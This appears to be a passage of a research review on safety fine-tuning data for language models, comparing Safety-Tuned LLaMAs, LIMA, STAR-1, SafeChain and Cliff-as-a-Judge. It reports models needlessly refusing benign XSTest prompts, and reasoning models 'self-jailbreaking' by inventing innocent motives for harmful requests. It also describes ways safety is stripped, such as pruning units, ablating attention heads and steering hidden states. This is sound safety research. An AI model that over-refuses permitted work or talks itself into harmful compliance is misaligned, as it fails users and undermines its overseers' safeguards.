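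The tasks also differ, since choosing the better of two translations into Filipino may be beyond a small model, but almost any model can decline a request. The difficult part of safety training is telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, and a capacity limit seems most likely there. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, the 3B model still refused more benign prompts that resembled jailbreaks than the 8B model did after the same kind of training. This is consistent with such a limit but far from proving it. Gao and colleagues tested only DPO and measured general quality, so their results provide little evidence about attack success or over-refusal.

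Both measures share a weakness, which is that they rank mislabeled examples at the top. A researcher could also use them together, by training on half of a set of hard prompts and then testing which prompts in the other half still draw harmful responses. Most of the jailbreaks would probably be easy after this training. The remaining prompts would be few enough to read, and each would be either an attack that needs its own training examples or a mislabeled harmless request.

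## A few hundred random examples in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

The claim that a little safety data is enough goes back largely to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which predates the work on ranking prompts by hardness. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning open models to follow instructions without including any safety examples. In the first version of the paper, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that "a little safety demonstration goes a long way." *Think Before Refusal* (2025) cites the study as a reason for using only 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000.

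### Adding safety examples to Alpaca

Every model in the study trained on the same 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with responses. The researchers added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions for their safety prompts at random from an Anthropic collection in which hired workers had tried to get harmful replies out of a model. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction, so that a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote the safe target responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed these by hand. They did not use the original replies because many were unsafe and few were refusals.

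The study trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four passes over the data. None of the models had earlier safety training. The smallest safety set made up half a percent of the training examples.

To measure harm, the researchers gave the models 418 harmful or controversial prompts. They scored the responses with OpenAI's moderation tool and with a classifier trained on the hired workers' ratings, which ranged from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Both methods give average scores rather than attack success rates.

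### How far harmfulness fell

Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and Bianchi and colleagues judged that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 500, the average score on malicious instructions was 1.22. The paper presents most of the results for different amounts of safety data as charts. The other two models followed a similar pattern, though the chart for LLaMA 13B in the conference supplement covers only 0, 100, 500 and 1,500 examples.

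The curve flattened on some tests but not all. When prompts asked the model to justify a dangerous act, such as shoving a potato into a car's exhaust pipe, refusals kept rising as the researchers added data.

A score of 1.22 is also hard to interpret. The classifier was trained only on conversations in which someone was trying to provoke harm, and it rated even ordinary helpful answers as harmful. A second version, with 2,000 helpful examples added to its training data, corrected this and showed the same downward trend. The trend is therefore probably real, but the scores do not show how often the safety-tuned models still gave harmful responses. "Enough" in this study means a large improvement, which is a weaker standard than a low failure rate.

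Later studies differ widely on how many safety examples it takes to reach diminishing returns. For *SAFEPATH* (2025), a method that works on the beginning of a reasoning model's chain of thought, 8 safety examples gave most of the benefit on one test. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports results for models that already had safety training and were being fine-tuned for a specific task. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to answer medical questions, its harmfulness score on one test was 18.9 with 100 safety examples mixed in, 15.1 with 500 and 12.5 with 1,000, so it was still falling at the largest size. The number needed seems to depend on the model, the training method and the test.

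### Ability and over-refusal

Adding safety examples did not make LLaMA 7B noticeably less capable. The table shows its accuracy on three question-answering tests and, in the last column, how often ChatGPT preferred its responses to an older OpenAI model's. All figures are percentages.

| Safety examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
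| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The AlpacaEval column is based on 300 prompts, so chance could move each figure by about five points either way. The apparent gain at 500 examples is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

The drawback was that models trained on more safety data were more often needlessly cautious about harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers tested this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set built to detect over-refusal. Some use an alarming word in an innocent sense, as in shooting a photo or killing weeds, and others are absurd questions, such as why black olives are weaker than men. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of the prompts. That is a serious fault, even though the true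 rate could be 14 points higher or lower with so few prompts.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind. The WildTeaming results support this, because over-refusal fell as the team added data that was half harmless. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, every added example was a response to a red-team prompt, so adding safety data also pushed the model harder toward refusing. Much of the study's case for stopping at a few hundred examples therefore depends on its safety data being one-sided, and the case is weaker for datasets that include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

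The share of safety examples in the training data rose along with their number, from 0.5% to 9%. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues separated the two by holding the number of safety examples at 1,000 and varying the amount of general data. Raising the safety share from 10% to 80% improved safety relatively little immediately after training and made the models less useful. This suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share, at least above 10%.

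### What a random draw can show

Safety-Tuned LLaMAs drew its safety prompts at random, without checking whether the models failed on them. The study therefore supports the claim that a small dataset can have a large effect, but it provides no evidence that hard prompts are better than easy ones or that careful selection is better than random selection. When later papers cite it in support of a small, carefully selected dataset, it supports only the small size.

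The largest safety set in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs had 2,000 examples, so the study could not show that a few hundred examples work as well as tens of thousands.

Almost any harmful prompt was hard for these models. LLaMA 7B failed on 44 of 50 malicious instructions before safety training, and its failure rate on the training prompts was probably similar. A random draw would therefore have consisted largely of hard prompts, as measured by harmful rate, leaving little for a hardness ranking to improve. By contrast, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has been through safety training, never gave a harmful response to just over half of the jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues tried, and it would refuse an even larger share of plain requests. A few hundred random plain prompts would mostly train such a model to do what it already does. The 2023 result therefore does not carry over directly to current models,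 which have more to gain from selection by hardness.

The tests also consisted mostly of plain harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues left out jailbreaks because direct requests are more common. They expected skilled attackers to get past their models. WildTeaming later found that adding examples well beyond 2,000 kept improving resistance to jailbreaks.

Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...") followed harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Style Breaks Safety* that a small amount of safety data protects a model better when its style matches that of the other fine-tuning data. A few hundred examples can cover only a limited number of ways of asking, which is a reason to choose varied ones.

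### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) had proposed an explanation for such results four months before *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the model has so little left to learn, a small set of examples should be enough.

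*LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples picked or written for quality and variety. People rated its responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate experiment with a 7B model, ChatGPT rated the responses no higher when the model was trained on up to 16 times as many examples from one source. Filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. These results support selecting examples as well as using few of them, though *LIMA* selected for quality, not hardness.

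The evidence on safety was much weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model declining a toxic or malicious request. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. When one user complained about a barking dog and asked what to slip into its food, the model recommended a drug and began to explain the dosing.

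Fine-tuning on good general examples does not by itself make a model safe. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 66% of the plain requests in AdvBench before fine-tuning and 84% after *LIMA*-style training, probably because the model had become better at following instructions of every kind.

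### A version for safety

Li and Kim (2024) adapted the idea to safety in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argue that a model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and give it a few standard ways to refuse. They describe this choice as an implicit binary classification task.

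Li and Kim do not derive a dataset size from the hypothesis, but learning theory gives a rough idea of what to expect. If the model's internal states already separate harmful from harmless requests, training only has to place a boundary between them. In the simplest case, the number of examples needed grows roughly as:

n ≈ d / ε

Here *d* is the number of features the boundary depends on and *ε* is the share of requests on the wrong side of it. When *d* is small, the first few hundred examples bring a large improvement, but cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about ten times as much data. Disguised requests seem to need more data than this. In WildTeaming's experiments, 30 times as much data cut failures on them only about fourfold, which suggests that the models did not start with a clean separation between disguised harmful requests and harmless ones.

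The same explanation applies to the XSTest result. Red-team prompts and ordinary Alpaca instructions lie far apart, so many boundaries could separate them. Some of those boundaries put "kill weeds" on the harmful side, and only examples that fall between the two groups can rule them out.

Bianchi and colleagues found some evidence that models recognize harm before any safety training. When they asked a model for its opinion of a hateful claim, it usually gave a safe answer, even without any safety training. When they told the same model to write an argument for the claim, it often complied.

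To find the parts of a model that safety depends on, Li and Kim removed 1.3% of the computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, choosing those that mattered most for safety and little for other tasks. Average attack success rose from 10.0% to 66.0%, while average accuracy on ability tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. Removing 1.4% of the units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised attack success from 15.5% to 86.5%. Refusal evidently relies on a small part of each model, but these experiments don't show how many examples it takes to train that part. Li and Kim also compared the internal states of models with and without safety training, and call that evidence "necessary but not enough."

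Chen and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the chat version while changing only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into a choice of next token. On the 7B model, harmful responses to AdvBench fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat version. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the chat version's 23.0%. The earlier layers therefore already held the information needed to refuse plain requests. This does not show that a few examples would have been enough, because the last layer was trained to copy a model that Meta had trained at much greater expense. None of the four tests measured over-refusal.

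### What later work has found

Critics objected that the original hypothesis was too vague to test, and that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first thousand examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer with a definition. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ when it has access to the pretrained model θ:

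C(δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ

The program can contain training examples, new weights or a prompt, so the definition lets us compare all three by program length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that the program is short for many tasks that would otherwise be complex.

Their results partly support both sides, because a little information can produce a good score but the best score takes far more. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on grade-school math from under 30% to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A smaller model, SmolLM3, kept improving up to around 6 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test safety, but the difference between a good score and the best one matters for safety because a failure rate that would be excellent in math may be unacceptable for weapon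 instructions.

Other work treats superficiality as a flaw. Chen and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 differs from the base version mostly in about the first ten tokens of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the way language models tend to continue in the direction they have started. Training can lower the loss by changing only the opening words to a refusal, because the rest will follow. An attacker who gets the model past those words meets little resistance. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, blame the assumption that a model will learn the safety decision on its own, and propose training it on that decision explicitly.

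*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious, concluding that the evidence fits the hypothesis for selected models and settings but does not show that later training affects only style. The shortcut is still a particular risk for small datasets like the one in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. Most of the safe targets in that dataset were refusals, often with a stock opening such as an apology, and a model can reproduce that opening without learning much about why the request was harmful.

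## One thousand examples chosen for quality in STAR-1

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models more than the opening words of a refusal by including the reasons for it in the training data. Each of their 1,000 examples contains a harmful request, a passage of reasoning that applies a written safety policy to it, and a short answer. The dataset is meant for reasoning models, and training on it made five of them much safer with little loss of reasoning ability. On two of these models, it was also compared with SafeChain, a dataset 40 times larger, and worked far better.

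### From 529,816 instructions to 40,961

The researchers collected 529,816 instructions from 18 public datasets. Nearly half came from WildJailbreak and about a third from BeaverTails, which draws partly on Anthropic's red-team prompts. The total only adds up if it includes WildJailbreak's two benign parts, so roughly a quarter of the prompts were harmless by design, although the paper describes the whole collection as harmful.

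Three rounds of filtering then removed prompts that were too similar to another prompt or to a test question. The first checked for shared runs of five to eight words, the second compared vocabulary, with more weight on rare words, and the third compared meaning. This left 40,961 prompts, about one in 13. If public safety data is this repetitive, it is less surprising that small subsets of it do well.

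GPT-4o sorted the remaining prompts into eight categories of harm, such as self-harm, privacy and intellectual property. Prompts that fitted none of them went into a ninth group, which held harmless requests and disputed ones, such as political topics that countries treat differently. The researchers left this group out because they wanted only requests that nearly everyone would call harmful. Excluding it avoids some of the labeling errors that affect hardness rankings, but it also removes borderline cases that could help a model learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

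### Reasoning from a written policy

Wang and colleagues wrote a short policy for each category, with an objective and a few rules. Under the self-harm policy, for example, the model should refuse to give instructions, respond with sympathy and suggest a helpline. Some policies allow partial help. If a user asks how famous hackers operated, the model can give a historical answer, but not instructions that someone could follow.

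DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, received each request together with the policy for that request's category. Its instructions were to cite only the relevant rules in its reasoning and decide whether to refuse, help safely or comply. The finished training examples omit the policy text, so the trained model has to recall the rules by itself. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI removed the policy in the same way.

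In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. The reasoning cites the harassment policy, states that the policy's first rule requires a refusal, and concludes that no other information would be appropriate. The answer is three sentences long and opens with a stock apology, so anything the model learns about why the request is harmful has to come mostly from the reasoning.

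### Scoring and balancing

GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- whether the reasoning and the answer were safe
- whether the reasoning used the relevant policy rules and no others
- whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer

Only responses that scored 10 on all three stayed in. There were 2,368 of them, or 5.8% of the pool.

This standard is partly about form. If a response applied only the right rules but left out some of their content, it would score 9 on the second criterion, and the filter would drop it even if it was safe. The filter probably also favors requests that clearly break a single rule, since these are the easiest to reason about without digressing.

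The last step reduced the 2,368 examples to 1,000 while evening out their sources and categories. Each example gets a discard score:

discard score = (share of examples from the same source) × (share of examples in the same category)

The score is zero unless the source's share and the category's share are both at least average. Although the paper calls the score a probability, the procedure always removes the example with the highest score, then recalculates the shares and repeats until 1,000 examples remain. Suppose 500 of the 2,368 examples come from one source, 600 belong to one category, and both shares are above average. An example in both groups scores 0.21 × 0.25, or about 0.05. An example from the same source in a rare category scores zero and is safe from removal. Examples with the same source and category have equal scores, so the formula does not determine which of them to remove.

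Wang and colleagues selected for the quality of the responses and the diversity of the prompts, but none of their steps tested whether the model to be trained would fail on a prompt. Most harmful prompts were hard for the models they trained anyway. DeepSeek had made these models by fine-tuning base versions of Qwen and Llama on output from R1, a process called distillation. Before safety training, the smallest model gave unsafe responses to 82% of the requests in StrongReject. Most harmful prompts were also hard for LLaMA 7B in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

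### Results on five reasoning models

The researchers trained five distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters for five passes over the 1,000 examples. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Making the data must have taken far more computing, because R1 generated about 41 reasoned responses for every one the team used.

Safety is the share of test prompts for which Llama Guard judged the response safe, or 100% minus the attack success rate. Each model gave one response per prompt, without random sampling. The average covers four tests: StrongReject and JBB-Behaviors, which contain plain requests; 370 of the most toxic conversations in WildChat; and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The last two columns show averages over five tests of math, science, coding and general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

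| Model | Safety before | Safety after | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 53.2 | 84.8 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 87.6 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 53.2 | 92.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 60.0 | 92.8 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 58.4 | 93.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

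Training on STAR-1 raised the safety of five models by an average of 40 points. Wang and colleagues note that the gain shrinks as models get larger, from 54.5 points to 27.7. This is because the larger models started out safer. Training removed 85% of the smallest model's failures and about 88% of the failures of each of the other four, so the data worked about equally well at every size.

The three largest models gave no unsafe response to any of the 313 StrongReject prompts, so their results on that test are identical. The real conversations in WildChat were harder, and between 8% and 13% of responses to them were still unsafe after training.

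Reasoning scores fell by 1.1 points on average, which could easily be chance. One of the five tests, the AIME 2024 math competition, has only 30 questions, so a single question changes a model's average across the five tests by two thirds of a point. On the largest test, MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, four of the five models did slightly better after training. The effect on coding is less clear, since the 7B, 8B and 14B models lost between 4 and 6 points on HumanEval while the 32B model gained 7.

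### How SafeChain was made

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already built a safety dataset with long reasoning. They drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a quarter from each of its four parts, and had a 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each prompt five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, then picked one of the five at random as the target. The resulting dataset has 40,000 examples, 22,112 of them benign.

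This filter tends to remove hard prompts. A prompt that draws a harmful response from the 70B model half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, and one that does so a fifth of the time has a 33% chance. Many of the removed prompts are probably also hard for the smaller distilled models, which learned from the same kind of data. STAR-1 could keep more of them because R1 was given the policy and could write a good response to a request it might otherwise have answered harmfully.

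Jiang and colleagues also trained the same models on the same 40,000 prompts with responses written by GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning. The first two result columns give the percentage of safe responses. LiveCodeBench is a coding test.

| Model and training data | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before training | 36.4 | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 7B, SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
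| Qwen 7B, GPT-3.5 responses | 95.2 | 96.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 8B, before training | 46.6 | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama 8B, SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 8B, GPT-3.5 responses | 98.1 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

SafeChain preserved coding ability but left the models unsafe on more than a third of the jailbreaks. With GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts, the models were safe on nearly all the jailbreaks but lost more than half of their LiveCodeBench score. The responses alone therefore account for a difference of 34 to 42 points in safety. This is better evidence for the importance of responses than anything in *STAR-1*, where the prompts change as well. It also means that SafeChain was a weak baseline because of its responses, and that a large dataset can do better.

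### One thousand against forty thousand

Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest models on SafeChain for comparison, using either all 40,000 examples or a random 1,000. They also made a second set of 1,000 examples from their own pool, with an average score of 7.7 instead of 10.

| Training data | Average safety, 1.5B | Average safety, 7B | WildJailbreak, 1.5B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
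| None | 35.8 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-scored | 76.0 | 83.9 | 70.4 | 74.0 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scored | 90.3 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 87.6 |

Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added 5.2 points on the 1.5B model and 3.5 on the 7B model. These figures may overstate the benefit, because most of the 1.5B model's gain came from JBB-Behaviors, which has only 100 prompts, while its scores on StrongReject and WildJailbreak fell slightly. If all 1,033 test prompts count equally, the gain is just under 3 points on each model, which could be chance in either case.

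Switching from 1,000 SafeChain examples to 1,000 medium-scored STAR-1 examples added 9.9 points on the 1.5B model and 16.8 on the 7B model. Switching from medium-scored to high-scored examples added another 14.3 and 9.4 points, respectively. Both changes had a larger effect than dataset size.

The paper credits the first of these gains to policy-based reasoning, but the two datasets differ in several other ways. STAR-1 draws on 18 sources and SafeChain on one. R1 wrote STAR-1's responses, while a 70B model wrote SafeChain's. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 was much safer than the 70B model, scoring 84.7% against 55.3% on StrongReject. All the STAR-1 prompts are harmful, compared with about 450 in a random sample of 1,000 from SafeChain. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain. Isolating the effect of the policies would require having R1 answer the same prompts with and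 without them.

The gain from high scores is easier to interpret, because both sets come from one pool and one generator, but it still does not show how much the filter improves on random selection. On GPT-4o's scale, a score of 6 or 7 means minor harmful elements for safety and inconsistent or unclear steps for reasoning. The medium set averages 7.7 across the three criteria, so it probably includes some visibly flawed responses. The comparison shows that training on flawed responses works less well, but training on a random sample from the pool might have produced better or worse results than training on the medium set. The prompts in the two sets also differ. Scoring several responses to each prompt, then training one model on the best and another on the middling ones, would remove that difference.

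Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. The 7B model that Wang and colleagues trained on SafeChain was safe on 64.9% of StrongReject, while the one Jiang and colleagues trained on the same data was safe on 53.4%. Before any safety training, the 14B model scored 68.4% in one paper and 42.8% in the other. Differences in the judge's version, the training settings or the text shown to the judge could explain this. The discrepancy is several times larger than the effect of 39,000 additional SafeChain examples.

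### No test against the full pool

The 2025 version of *STAR-1*, including its appendix, doesn't report training on all 40,961 examples, which would test whether the chosen 1,000 match the full pool. It also doesn't report training on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool. The main text of the 2026 conference version reports neither run.

So STAR-1 beats a different, larger dataset. Of the three kinds of comparison, this is the weakest evidence about size or selection. It does not show that the other 40,000 examples in STAR-1's own pool were unnecessary. Training on them might have raised safety on WildChat and WildJailbreak, where the trained models still failed, or lowered it by adding flawed responses. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which selects examples using signals inside the model, did compare its 700 examples with the pool they came from.

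The missing runs would not be hard to do, since Wang and colleagues have released both the full pool and the selected examples. At the speed they report, training the 8B model for five passes over the full pool would take about 31 hours on the same eight GPUs, and the random control would take another 45 minutes.

### Overlap with the test sets

WildJailbreak is both the largest source of STAR-1's collected prompts and one of its four tests. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team removed any training prompt that closely matched a test question in wording (based on runs of eight words), vocabulary or meaning. These three checks, described in the appendix, should have caught copies and close paraphrases.

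The checks cannot remove the similarity between prompts made by the same method. Nearly half of the collected instructions came from WildJailbreak, although *STAR-1* describes it as one of the harder tests outside the training distribution. The 32B model's score of 93.6% may therefore be higher than it would be on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

But the overlap does not explain the lead over SafeChain. SafeChain takes all its prompts from WildJailbreak, so it should have had the greater advantage on that test, but it trailed high-scored STAR-1 by 13 points on the 1.5B model and 18 on the 7B model.

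A model trained on STAR-1 may also be tested on prompts from its training data. STAR-1's sources include HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which were built as tests, and two collections that draw on AdvBench. A researcher who evaluates a STAR-1 model on any of these should first check which prompts were used in training.

### Removing the reasoning

To test what the reasoning contributed, Wang and colleagues deleted it from the 1,000 examples and trained on the answers alone. They did this with three distilled reasoning models and with three ordinary chat models that had already had safety training. The table gives average safety.

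| Model | Before | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Chat Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Chat Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Chat Llama 8B | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The reasoning helped the smallest reasoning model a lot and the 8B model modestly, but the chat models did better without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar style of response disrupted the safety behavior the chat models already had.

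Results from Jiang and colleagues help explain why reasoning models need safety training on their reasoning as well as their answers. Jiang and colleagues judged the two separately for models in the DeepSeek-R1 family. On StrongReject, 61% of responses with unsafe reasoning ended in an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of those with safe reasoning. Training on answers alone leaves the reasoning uncorrected, and it can still lead the model to comply with a harmful request.

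Stopping the model from reasoning also makes it safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the distilled 7B model to begin with an empty reasoning section, its safety rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongReject and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak, without any training. The model evidently could already refuse these requests, as the superficial safety alignment hypothesis would predict. However, this method removes the reasoning that makes such a model worth using.

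This may also be why training on GPT-3.5's responses made the models so safe and so much worse at coding. Forty thousand examples without reasoning could have taught the models to skip reasoning, while STAR-1's 1,000 answer-only examples were perhaps too few to have this effect. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Reasoning models may not need long quotations from a policy, either. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, 2026) found that short or fixed-template reasoning gave comparable safety. If that holds for data like STAR-1's, selecting examples for detailed citation of policy rules may have excluded many that would have taught the model just as well.

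### Over-refusal and its repair

STAR-1 contains 1,000 harmful prompts and no benign ones. The same one-sided design caused over-refusal in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and *Self-Mined Hardness*, and it had a similar effect here. On XSTest prompts that should be answered, two STAR-1 models had an average compliance score of 68.9%, counting a full answer as 1 and a partial refusal as one half.

To fix this, GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, a request to email the boss a link that installs a virus became a request to email a link with computer security tips. R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, reasoning and willingness to answer. Of the 915 examples with full marks, the researchers tried adding 100, 500 or all of them to the training data.

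Adding benign examples raised the average compliance score on XSTest to 78.1%, so the models still withheld over a fifth of the help they should have given. Average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. This means unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, an increase of more than half, which looks larger than the modest compromise Wang and colleagues describe. The largest version of the dataset with benign examples has 1,915 examples, nearly twice the advertised size.

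The test favored the repair because the rewritten requests closely resemble XSTest's questions. Benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, which the models in *Self-Mined Hardness* refused most often, would have been a harder test.

Over-refusal also matters for the comparison with SafeChain, more than half of which is benign. When *ThinkSafe* trained a different model on SafeChain, over-refusal was no higher than 2%. The models and tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some of STAR-1's lead in safety probably comes from training models to refuse more readily. The fairest comparison would have been between the repaired dataset and all 40,000 SafeChain examples, with over-refusal measured for both.

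## Seven hundred examples chosen by internal signals in Cliff-as-a-Judge

Wang and colleagues chose the STAR-1 examples by the quality of their responses, without checking how the model to be trained handled each prompt. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (October 2025) selects prompts using that model's internal state. Its method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, picks harmful prompts for which the internal state seems to point toward refusal through most of the reasoning, then away from it just before the answer. Training on 700 such prompts gave most of the safety improvement from training on a pool of 40,000.

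### A probe that reads refusal

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to detect some property. Here the property is whether the model is about to refuse:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

The hidden state is *h*, the probe learns *w* and *b*, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

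The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples. The refusal examples were harmful requests from AdvBench for which the first 32 tokens of the model's response included a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The non-refusal examples were harmless conversations from UltraChat, a general dataset. Each example consisted of the prompt, the reasoning and the closing template, a short fixed string that marks the end of the reasoning. The probe's only input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token. It classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly and also worked well on requests from JailbreakBench.

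The researchers then applied the probe to every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score on harmful prompts rose gradually, leveled off and then fell sharply over the last few tokens. They call the level stretch the plateau and the fall the refusal cliff.

Safer reasoning models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The plateau in unsafe models was about as high as in safer models of the same family, so they differed only at the end. The cliff occurred in the closing template, whose wording hardly varies between responses, and was steeper in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. Jiang and colleagues had already found that forcing an empty reasoning section increased refusals.

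### What the plateau measures

The researchers conclude that these models intend to refuse and that something suppresses the intention at the last moment. But the probe may only detect harmful subject matter. That would have separated its training examples just as well, since all the refused prompts were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless.

The cliff shows that the probe picks up more than subject matter at the last token, because the score falls there even though the request is still harmful. There is no such check on its scores earlier in the reasoning, because the researchers trained it only on last tokens. A high plateau there might mean that the model has detected the harm but is not heading towards a refusal.

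Other evidence makes this plausible. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models that do not reason before answering. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the template that follows the request, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Removing that template cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. In these models, much of the decision to refuse therefore forms while the model processes the template. If reasoning models work the same way, the cliff may be the point where an unsafe model first settles on answering, rather than where it reverses an earlier decision to refuse.

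The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of the DeepSeek-R1 family, about 95% of the unsafe answers on StrongReject and about 85% of those on WildJailbreak followed reasoning that was itself unsafe. If the models had been set to refuse until their last few tokens, their reasoning should have looked safe much more often.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, give a different account of how the refusal is lost. Reasoning models often invent an innocent motive for a harmful request. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, for instance, a model may assume that the user is a security professional testing a shop's defenses. In more than 85% of such cases, the model's reasoning had also included a statement that the request was harmful. Yong and Bach measured a signal of the request's perceived harmfulness in the hidden states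 of one model, s1.1-7B, and found that it weakened after such a sentence. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, the signal barely changed.

That loss occurs in the middle of the reasoning, not at its end. Both accounts can be right, because the studies used different probes and Yong and Bach's explanation covers only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

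A probe at a single token also misses whatever the written reasoning contributes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to turn refusals into compliance by shifting the hidden states of the distilled Llama 8B model, one of the two models on which Cliff-as-a-Judge was tested. This worked in 39% of cases when they left the reasoning intact and in 70% when they deleted it, so the text of the reasoning was evidently helping to sustain the refusal.

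The probe may still be useful for selecting examples. If the plateau reflects recognition of harm and the final score reflects what the model is about to do, a large gap between them marks requests that the model identifies as harmful but answers anyway.

### From the cliff to a selection score

The researchers traced the cliff to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They fed each head's output into the probe separately and found a small number, mostly in deeper layers, that pushed the refusal score down. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. This drop is stronger evidence than a higher refusal score, which was to be expected because the researchers used that score to choose the heads.

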